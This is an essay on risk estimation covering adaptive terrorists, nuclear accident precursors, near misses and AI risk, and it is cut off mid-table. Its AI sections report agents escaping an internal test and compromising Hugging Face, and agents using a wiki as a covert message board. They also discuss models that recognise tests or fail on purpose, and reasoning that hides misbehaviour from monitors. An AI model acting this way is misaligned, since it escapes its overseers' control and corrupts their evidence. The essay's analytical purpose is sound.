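Publishing an expert's estimate of how often a pump fails doesn't affect the pump, but an attacker who reads an estimate of where he is likely to strike can choose somewhere else. Even if he never sees the estimate, he can see the guards and barriers a government put up because of it.

### Forty guards and two targets

Suppose a terrorist group plans to attack either a railway station or a stadium. A successful attack would kill 100 people at either place. Without guards, the chance of success is 60% at the station and 50% at the stadium. Analysts studying past attacks estimate an 80% chance that the group will choose the station. The government has 40 guards, and each one lowers the chance of success by one percentage point at the place where he is posted.

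An analyst who treats the 80% as fixed will send all 40 guards to the station:

expected deaths = 100 × (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 26

But the group can see the guards. It now has a 20% chance of success at the station and a 50% chance at the stadium, so it attacks the stadium, and the expected number of deaths is 50. The 80% estimate may have been right while the station was unguarded, but acting on it made it wrong. With 25 guards at the station and 15 at the stadium, the chance of success is 35% at both, so expected deaths are 35 whichever target the group picks. The analyst would have rejected that plan because 35 is more than 26.

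Attackers do change targets in this way. After the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the United States spent several hundred million dollars strengthening or moving its embassies. Woo (2005), in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, reports that terrorists in Istanbul scouted the American mission in 2003 but planned no attack because of its security. They bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of HSBC instead.

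### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

The first examples in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) concern attackers who can read the defender's analysis. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. One attacker picks the third because the defender will be ready for the top two and the bottom two would probably fail, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen. Another attacker trusts the ranking and picks whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. That forecast would come true even if a random-number generator had produced it.

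Keeping the analysis secret doesn't solve the problem. In the main example, both sides know that plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which would cut the deaths to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would cut them to 200,000. The attacker wants only to succeed, so a standard risk assessment predicts plan B and recommends defending against it alone.

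Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case he uses it. Otherwise he falls back on A, which succeeds 30% of the time. The expected numbers of lives saved are

defending against B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct. The assessment was wrong because it assumed that the attacker would choose based only on what the defender knew.

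The chance that the attacker chooses A is zero if he can learn nothing useful, 40% if he can test B, and 30% if he can test both plans and prefers A when both would work. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can find out therefore can't settle on one figure. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Their numbers give the following expected deaths:

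| What the attacker can find out | Defend against B only | Defend against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Defending against both is the robust choice, but if the attacker can't learn anything, it results in 60,000 more deaths on average than defending against B alone.

An attacker who can test both plans attacks less often but succeeds more often. The chance that at least one plan works is 72%, compared with 60% for an attacker who has to gamble on B. This counts against another suggestion by Brown and Cox, that the defender is safest against an attacker who can test both plans because he will call off some attacks.

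Records of past attacks can mislead a defender too. In another of their invented examples, the defender can strengthen defences against only one of two types of attack and knows only the totals in the first row below.

| | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
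| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

Elite and non-elite attackers both succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. Type A looks four times as dangerous only because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks. If the defender strengthens defences against type A and the attackers switch to type B, each group's success rate will roughly double.

Brown and Cox were criticising a formula used by the US Department of Homeland Security:

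risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

The middle term depends on the attacker's patience as well as on the target. Suppose an attack on the station has a 90% chance of success on one day in ten, when the station is short of guards, and a 30% chance on other days. An attacker who strikes on a random day has a 36% chance of success, while one who waits for a short-staffed day has a 90% chance against the same defences.

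### The dispute over the bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the department completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, to guide spending on biodefence. It used an event tree, a method from nuclear safety, to divide each attack into 17 stages. Some stages were terrorists' decisions, such as the choice of target, and others were opportunities to stop them. Experts supplied the probabilities for both.

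A National Research Council committee, which reviewed the assessment at the department's request, advised in 2008 against using it for decisions until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. The committee objected mainly that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be "an output of analysis, not an input". *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of the committee's report, explains that if scientists discovered an agent was much deadlier than anyone had thought, the model would raise the number of deaths but not the chance that terrorists would choose that agent. The model also assumed a steady rate of attacks, even though the government would change its defences after any detected attack, including a foiled one, and the analysts would have to start again.

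Other faults were unrelated to adversaries. The department had scaled its results so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1, without publishing the number it divided by. If better detectors had cut the deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of the scaled results would have changed. The formula for repeated attacks was also wrong. For terrorists with a 90% chance of getting away with each further attack, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The original formula gave 1.25, and a revised version gave 91.

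Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, explained the committee's view by applying the same method to 9/11. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as the target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying them would have made the attack look insignificant. This is not quite fair to event trees, because a small probability can be correct for one scenario among thousands, and the tree for one biological agent had 192,928 scenarios. The comparison is more persuasive about how attackers choose. Al-Qaeda was looking for a scenario that would serve its aims, so an average over all scenarios was a poor guide to what it would do.

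The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attacker's choice. The first is a decision tree, in which each side chooses its moves and chance determines only things like how well an agent spreads. The second has three steps: the defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the best attack, and the defender responds with what it has bought. The third is a game in which the consequences of each pair of choices vary at random. The committee wanted the department to explore such models in addition to event trees.

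These models estimate the damage from an attack chosen to get round the defences, so they don't have to predict what terrorists will do. The committee described this as a conservative estimate of risk. It can show which defence would help most, but not how likely an attack is.

The Department of Homeland Security promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations. Two years later, the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called the department's response incremental. The review found that the department's models of floods, earthquakes and hurricanes were close to the state of the art, based on extensive data and successfully tested against experience. It found none of the department's terrorism models adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid.

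Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of event trees. They thought that no single method was likely to be enough in such a new field, and that expected losses were a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that every probability, whether of an earthquake or an attack, depends on what the analyst currently knows. On this view, event trees remain useful if analysts model attackers' choices and update the probabilities as they learn more.

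This would work for the station and the stadium if the analyst recalculated the 80% before posting the guards. But to do that she needs a model of how the group chooses, which is what the committee had asked for. The two sides are therefore closer than they sound, and they differ more over how much analysts can know. Ezell replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have.

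Ezell also objected that toy examples don't show whether the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is true, but their examples show only that fixed probabilities can lead to the wrong defence, not how often they do. Neither of their papers tests the alternatives on real attacks.

They also warned against trusting a high overall accuracy score. A US military project for predicting political crises came close to its target of 80% accuracy with simple models that relied on what had happened in the previous period. A model that only predicts a repeat of the previous period misses every new outbreak of conflict.

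### How insurers price terrorism

Insurers lost more than $40 billion on 9/11 and afterwards needed a way to price terrorism. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* describes a model the company sells, which simulates more than 90,000 attacks on 9,800 targets. RMS argues that terrorists behave consistently enough to model because they want the most damage for the least effort and because the security services limit what they can do. They prefer famous targets and weapons that are easy to get. Five urban areas account for more than three-quarters of the expected loss in the United States.

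Large plots are also hard to keep secret. If each of *n* members independently has a chance *q* of giving the plot away, then

P(plot stays secret) = (1 − q)ⁿ

With *q* at 20%, a lone attacker stays hidden 80% of the time, a pair 64% and a group of ten 11%. In RMS's model, the chance of discovery depends on group size in a similar way. The company notes that Osama bin Laden wanted no more than ten people in any plot against the American homeland.

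RMS agrees with the National Research Council that an attack changes the chance of the next one, but it thinks the direction of that change is predictable. A government that has suffered a major attack tightens security, whereas nobody could stop four hurricanes from striking Florida in 2004. Woo, who works for RMS, considered three or more major attacks at separate times in one year extremely unlikely. RMS concludes that the yearly number of attacks on the United States is "quite narrowly bounded".

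The count of successful plots is too small to establish this. RMS counts three major plotters who got past the American authorities between 9/11 and the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. Including Boston, that is four in less than twelve years. If such plots occurred at random, four would be consistent with a rate anywhere from about one a decade to nearly one a year. RMS narrows the range by also studying foiled plots and near misses, but that works only while the security services remain as effective as they were. The company says that terrorism can't be modelled in countries with weak security services, except at a few heavily guarded properties.

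Insurers were cautious about the largest losses. RMS put the uncertainty in yearly losses at almost six times the average loss. Insurers nearly always excluded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a federal programme covered most of the cost of very large losses from other attacks. The head of one large insurer, ACE, said he wouldn't offer terrorism cover without the programme. The insurers' experience therefore supports pricing government-backed cover for conventional bombs much more strongly than it supports putting a probability on the worst attacks.

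### What a game-theoretic model needs to know

An analyst who knows what an attacker wants can use game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, to calculate where the attacker will strike. Woo points out that the theory doesn't require the attacker to want money or even to survive, only to act consistently on his preferences. But the analyst has to identify those preferences correctly. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) often telephoned vague warnings before its bombs went off, because mass casualties would have reduced its support. A model based on the IRA's aims would have been badly wrong about Al-Qaeda.

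The example of the station and the stadium shows what the analyst gains by knowing the attacker's aims and loses by getting them wrong. Suppose the group either cares only about deaths or values a success at the station twice as highly because the station is famous. The table gives the expected deaths.

| Guards at station and stadium | Group cares only about deaths | Group values the station twice as highly |
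|---|---|---|
| 40 and 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 36 and 4 | 46 | 24 |
| 25 and 15 | 35 | 35 |

With 36 guards at the station, a group that particularly values the station as a target still attacks it, despite having only a 24% chance of success. A group that cares only about deaths attacks the stadium instead, with a 46% chance of success.

The methods differ in how much they assume about these aims. Worst-case models of attack and defence assume that the attacker wants to do as much harm as he can, so the analyst needs to know only his capabilities. In this example, they lead to a 25–15 split of the guards. Standard game theory looks for an equilibrium, a pair of plans that neither side would gain by changing alone. It usually assumes common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other's aims and knows that the other knows its own. *Adversarial risk analysis* drops this assumption, as *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis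 Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains. The analyst instead assigns probabilities to what the attacker might want and believe. In this example, posting 36 guards at the station beats the 25–15 split only if she is more than 50% sure that the group prizes the station. She therefore has to guess the probability of each motive instead of guessing the probability of each attack directly.

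### Many criminals and few strategists

Burglars adapt to defences too, yet insurers price burglary without modelling anyone's motives. Suppose a country has 10,000 burglars, each with an independent 10% chance of breaking into a house this month. The expected total is 1,000, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 30

so the total will nearly always fall between 940 and 1,060. When some burglars respond to better locks by moving to other streets, the national total may hardly change, and if it does, the insurer can see the change in next year's claims. This depends on the burglars acting independently. If somebody publishes an easy way to open the most common lock, thousands of them may use it in the same week.

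A single group with a 10% chance of mounting a catastrophic attack this year produces either one attack or none, and there are no other groups whose decisions would average out with its own. Woo draws a similar distinction within terrorism. Kidnappings and shootings may occur more or less at random, but spectacular attacks don't, because each one leads governments to strengthen their defences. Attackers may also wait, so ten years without an attack could mean that a group has given up or that it hasn't yet found the weakness it is looking for.

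## Near misses and other warning events

Analysts can learn a good deal from near misses, even though a decade without an attack is weak evidence about a patient attacker. Precursors, events that complete part of the path to a catastrophe, are far more common than catastrophes, so analysts can use them to estimate the rate of an accident that has never happened.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied precursors in this way since 1979. In 1978, the reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study had recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to real events at nuclear plants. According to *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004), the agency set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme a few months after the Three Mile Island accident.

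### From near misses to a meltdown rate

The programme's analysts take the faults that occurred as given and calculate the chance that the rest of an accident would have followed. Consider again the reactor with two backup pumps, and suppose that its failures are independent. A power cut on its own has a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending in a meltdown. If the power fails while one pump is away for repair, cooling depends on the other pump and the valve, and the staff still have a 10% chance of being too late with the fire engine:

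P(meltdown | power cut, one pump missing) ≈ (0.01 + 0.0001) × 0.1 ≈ 0.001

The result, about 1 in 1,000, is the event's conditional probability of core damage. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an event generally counts as a precursor if this probability is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. If inspectors find a broken pump but no power cut has occurred, analysts instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

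Adding up these probabilities gives an estimated rate:

meltdowns per reactor-year ≈ (sum of the conditional probabilities) / (reactor-years of operation)

Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain the logic of the precursor method in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. An ordinary risk assessment adds up every way an accident could start, weighting each by its probability. The precursor method adds up only the events that occurred, so the weights come from how often each kind of event has happened.

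Suppose 100 reactors run for ten years without a meltdown and have these precursors:

| Number of precursors | Chance of a meltdown, given each | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 1 in 50 | 0.020 |
| Total | | 0.025 |

Dividing 0.025 by 1,000 reactor-years gives one meltdown per 40,000 reactor-years. The 3/*n* rule, which uses only the fact that no meltdown occurred, gives an upper limit of one per 333 reactor-years.

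But four-fifths of the sum comes from one event. The estimated rate would be about 1 in 4,900 if the analysts had put that event's probability at 1 in 5, and 1 in 200,000 if the event had never happened. Risk in the real record is similarly concentrated. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

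### The valve that stuck twice

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced water flow to a steam generator. A relief valve opened nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2016 Annual Report* (2017) puts the conditional probability of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and led to a partial meltdown.

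The highest figure on the NRC's list is 40%, for the 1975 fire at Browns Ferry, which an engineer started while using a candle to check for air leaks. Davis-Besse appears again for 2002, when cracks and corrosion were found in the lid of the reactor vessel, along with weaknesses in the emergency cooling. The analysts' figure for these problems combined is 6 in 1,000.

For their first report, the programme's analysts examined about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. These implied a rate of severe core damage of about 1 in 430 per reactor-year, about 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. For 1980 and 1981 the rate was about 1 in 6,000. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems, added protection and fewer linked failures. He warns against inferring trends across the programme's reports, because its criteria and models kept changing,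 but the analysts used the same methods for these two periods. The fall is therefore better supported than either rate, since those early models were crude.

Wheatley and colleagues estimate that the American rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, to a level that agrees with ordinary risk assessments. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the conditional probabilities come from the same kind of model. If the models leave out a route to a meltdown, both estimates will be too low. The NRC also once compared its precursor totals with predicted meltdown rates, but many people thought the comparison inappropriate, and the 2016 report doesn't attempt it.

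The method works only if the event lies on the path to the catastrophe and analysts know the chance of the remaining steps. Even reactors meet these conditions only roughly. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models failed to capture 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. Estimates for single events can also change a lot. After a fire at the Robinson plant in 2010, the first estimate was 4 in 100,000. The final estimate was ten times as high, partly because the first analysts didn't yet know that the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps had lost cooling. For a power failure at the Catawba plant in 2012, the estimate fell from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in a million.

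### False alarms of nuclear war

In November 1979 a training program made a massive Soviet attack appear on live American warning screens. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. Either alarm could have led to nuclear war, since a leader who believed it might have launched in reply. Scouras, who reviewed the historical evidence, thinks the Cold War's close calls and false alarms were arguably more likely than a deliberate decision to lead to nuclear use.

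The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) describes how analysts can calculate the probability of a war scenario as a chain of conditional probabilities and revise their beliefs after a false alarm. The last probabilities in the chain, such as the chance that a false alarm leads to war, are the hardest to estimate. Suppose there were four serious false alarms in 40 years. The rate of war from false alarms was 1% a year if each alarm had a 1 in 10 chance of starting one, but 0.001% a year if the chance was 1 in 10,000. At the usual 95% confidence level, four alarms without a war rule out only chances above 53% per alarm.

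People can also draw opposite lessons from the same false alarms, because the probability of catching such an error is unknown. One analyst may conclude that the checks work, because somebody caught the error each time, while another may conclude that a different officer on Petrov's shift would have passed the warning up.

That probability also depends on when the alarm comes. HuffPost's *The Top 10 Reasons to Reduce the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* reports that John F. Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to nuclear war at between 33% and 50%. Few people knew more about the crisis than Kennedy. But someone who believes that both leaders would have backed down at the last moment might put the chance at 1 in 100, and the peaceful ending is less than twice as likely under that estimate as under Kennedy's.

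In the 1960s, several American bombers crashed with thermonuclear weapons on board or dropped them by accident. Engineers adopted a rule that if a weapon's conventional explosive detonated at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million. But the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) finds that few assessments explored in detail how a nuclear weapons accident might lead to war during a crisis. The United States ended its round-the-clock flights of armed bombers without waiting for an estimate of that risk.

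### When a near miss looks like a success

A near miss can be analysed only if someone recognises it as one. The management scholars Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people do in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked students, NASA staff and contractors to judge a fictional manager who had skipped checks before launching a spacecraft. His decisions were the same in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. In one, the mission went smoothly. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the craft. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the smooth mission.

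Dillon and Tinsley also had people operate a simulated Mars rover. A severe storm was almost certain, and it had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels if they drove on. Three-quarters of those told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed chose to drive, compared with 13% of those told nothing about earlier storms.

Some of that confidence is reasonable, because surviving a storm is evidence about how dangerous storms are. Suppose the 40% came from four failures in ten earlier storms, and the rover then survived three more. The estimate should fall to 4 in 13, or 31%. But a rover with a 40% risk of failure per storm would survive three storms 22% of the time, so its record doesn't prove that it is safe.

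Feynman found the same reasoning at NASA before the *Challenger* accident. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights. In a test, a seal failed only when it was cut three times as deep as the erosion, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never intended the seals to erode, and that nobody understood the erosion well enough to predict how deep it would go on the next flight.

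In later experiments with Matthew Cronin, Tinsley and Dillon found that people took more precautions when a description of a near miss stressed how close the harm had come. The NRC relies less on how people react, because American law requires nuclear plants to report specified kinds of event whether or not the staff found them alarming. Sattison notes that the agency also keeps permanent inspectors at every plant.

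### OpenAI's published incidents

AI companies have begun to publish their own near misses. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most of the cases dated from May or June. The company also disclosed in July that agents had broken out of an internal test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

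Such events could plausibly lead to something worse, but nobody can turn them into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents performed. Nineteen cases would be a rate of about 1 in 53,000 if the agents performed a million tasks, but about 1 in 500 million if they performed ten billion. Companies have some of these counts. For example, AiNews reports that an automated monitor at OpenAI has reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. That count covers one kind of work at one company, and an analyst would need a count of tasks in the setting where each incident occurred.

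Reporting is also uneven. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI has acknowledged that neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. When agents used a German wiki as a message board, it treated this as another instance of a problem it had already described in its research. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by the testing organisation METR, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. This difference is more likely to reflect how much each company had published than how often its agents misbehave.

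Databases compiled from news stories can't fill the gap. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) is a short AI-generated summary of press coverage. It reports breaches at outside companies but also reports that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both can be true if the agents attacked other companies' computers while running on OpenAI's. An analyst would need to know whether that is what happened, because an agent that has copied itself elsewhere is much harder to stop. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

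Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was preparing its own framework for reporting such incidents, and that some safety researchers doubted a voluntary one would be enough. It also reported OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of its new Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If this causes monitors to miss more incidents, the published count could fall even as the real number rises. For example, if a company's agents misbehave 100 times one year and its monitors catch 80% of the cases, it would report 80 incidents. If the agents misbehave 150 times the next year and the monitors catch 40%, it would report 60.

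The chance that an incident grows into a catastrophe is the hardest figure to estimate. For a stuck valve, an event tree lists what else has to fail before the core melts. There is no agreed list for an agent that breaks into another company's servers, and the later steps depend on how quickly people notice and what they do. The chances for the 19 incidents would sum to 0.000019 if each had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of growing into a catastrophe, and to 0.019 if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance. Both sums would be based on the systems of mid-2026, which OpenAI has since replaced with more capable ones.

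### A simulated company network

Tests avoid some of these problems because the testers know how many times they ran them. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Zero Energy is a simulated computer network for practising attacks, and both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every completed run.

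This is good evidence about one step on a path. Ten successes in ten runs, for example, would put the chance of success above 74% by the 95% standard. But that chance applies only to the test conditions. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result also doesn't indicate how often anyone will attempt such an attack or how much damage it would cause.

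The speed of the change matters as much as the result. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. An estimate of this step based on the models of early 2026 would have been badly out of date by December.

### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, an AI system may be able to tell a test from real work and behave differently. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests it will misbehave about once instead of ten times, so the estimated rate will be a tenth of the true one. Running more tests won't correct the error, because the system will recognise most of those too.

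This affects reassuring results more than alarming ones. A system can behave well because it has recognised a test, or hide an ability by failing on purpose, but it can't take over a network without the skill to do so. The two Astra models' success is therefore firm evidence of what they can do under those conditions. Failure on the same network would be weaker evidence of inability, because the testers would have to rule out deliberate failure.

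## AI misuse and AI accidents measured against the conditions

Estimating damage from a test result on a simulated network requires data on real attackers and their victims. Cybercrime has more of this data than any other kind of AI misuse, because criminals attack many companies every year and some victims report their losses.

### Nine models of cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the six-step method to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The attacks range from phishing emails from amateurs to theft of secrets by a leading state's hackers, and include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure.

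The model of ransomware against small companies starts from a baseline without AI. It assumes ten criminal groups that each make 200 attacks a year. An attack has a 6.4% chance of success, and a success costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Many of the inputs come from industry sources that disagree. Two firms found that about 30% of victims pay the ransom, while a survey by the security company Sophos implied that more than half do. The average recovery cost in Sophos's surveys rose from $1.8 million in 2023 to $2.8 million in 2024, then fell to $1.5 million in 2025. Last year's cost is therefore only a rough guide to next year's, even before accounting for any effect of AI.

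But an outsider can check the baseline against estimates of actual ransom payments. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in this trade earned as much as those in the model, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis put payments in 2024 at $813 million. The 3,000 is also an estimate, so the agreement may be partly luck, but a baseline wrong by a factor of ten would probably have failed the check.

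Murray and colleagues then linked the attackers' chances to what AI systems can do. They considered about two dozen benchmarks and used two. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. In October 2025 the best results they used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive or pressure people, so the model uses cryptography puzzles as a stand-in for skill at extorting a ransom.

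Of the 43 security experts asked to estimate AI's effect on the ransomware model, nine agreed. For the other eight models, a language model produced the estimates by answering as five experts with different backgrounds. It also produced estimates for the ransomware model, and the table gives these as ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Ransomware against small companies | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves every benchmark task |
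|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 4 to 58 | 5 to 64 |
| Attacks per group each year | 71 to 588 | 72 to 712 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 0.4% to 15% | 1.3% to 18% |
| Damage per year | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |
| Likeliest damage per year | $103 million | $196 million |

The top of the damage range in the first column is 200 times the bottom, and the two columns overlap almost completely. The most likely damage in the first column is nearly the same as the $102 million baseline, but that doesn't mean AI made no difference, because the baseline is a simple multiplication and the other figure is the peak of a skewed distribution. The human experts expected AI to increase the damage much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. One human expert apparently overlooked the baseline he or she had been shown and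 gave an estimate with AI that was a third of it.

In seven of the nine models, the AI available in October 2025 raised the expected damage, most of all in phishing. It lowered the expected damage from espionage and from ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts said this was because AI tools of that period would hinder skilled attackers. But they had also replaced wide, skewed baseline ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, and cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average whether or not AI helps attackers. Readers can detect this flaw because the paper describes how the estimates were combined.

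Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, and they leave out any response by defenders. The benchmark scores are also old. The second column is probably closer to the present than the first, since OpenAI's latest models can take over a simulated company network without help.

Still, events can prove these estimates wrong fairly soon. In the paper that sets out the method, Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts ten times the baseline damage when real losses don't change from year to year. Total losses are also steadier when they come from many criminals making separate decisions than from one strategic attacker.

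### An epidemic caused by people

A biological attack with mass casualties has almost no record to count. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various assumptions. These are the experts' medians:

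| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and the nonprofit SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' figures then implied a risk of 1.5%. But experts who thought the result was years away may have treated it as a sign of much more advanced AI in general, and might have given a lower figure if they had known that o3 could do it.

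The past record supports neither figure. No known deliberate attack has caused an epidemic of this size in the fifty or so years since genetic engineering began. By the 3/*n* rule, that limits the rate to at most 6% a year, 20 times the experts' baseline of 0.3%. Lowering the limit to 0.3% would take a thousand years without such an attack.

Even the 6% limit applies only while the number of people able to make a dangerous virus stays about the same. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates that about 89,000 people could carry out such an attack alone. If AI taught laboratory skills to another 10% of science and engineering graduates and helped with planning, the number would rise to about 981,000. If the newcomers were as likely to attack as the others, the limit would rise from 6 attacks per century to 66, and fifty years without an attack would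 be almost no guide to the next ten.

Righetti expects the newcomers to be less inclined to attack than trained biologists, so the estimated risk rises less than the number of capable people. The estimated annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% without the AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). Six subject experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

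Experiments can measure some of the model's six quantities. For example, a trial can measure how many graduates learn to make a harmless virus with an AI system's help. But the model also depends on the share of those graduates who would try to make a dangerous virus in a given year, which no trial can measure. Righetti's baseline for that share is about one in 33 million, and the model's final answer is proportional to it.

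The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial of the laboratory part in 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6% completed the three core tasks, compared with 5.2% of those who also had AI systems. These percentages match five people out of 76 and four out of 77, which are too few to rule out that AI doubled the success rate. The AI systems also date from the summer of 2025 and were much weaker than those of late 2026.

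Forecasters had expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, and virologists made the worst predictions. When Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the result, their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a sensible response to a small trial of one step. The spread of the estimates is more troubling. Before the trial, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200, and the people who predicted the trial best gave much the same median as everyone else. The estimates moved closer together afterwards, but the forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then.

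Forecasters can't agree on the past rate because the survey counted accidental releases as well as attacks. Someone who believes that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory would count at least one such epidemic in fifty years, or 2% a year, about seven times the median forecast. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed least about natural pathogens. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from those at 0.85%, and the superforecasters at 1%.

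### Self-driving taxis

A self-driving taxi does one job, and American regulators require its operator to report crashes. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its record with that of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
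| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
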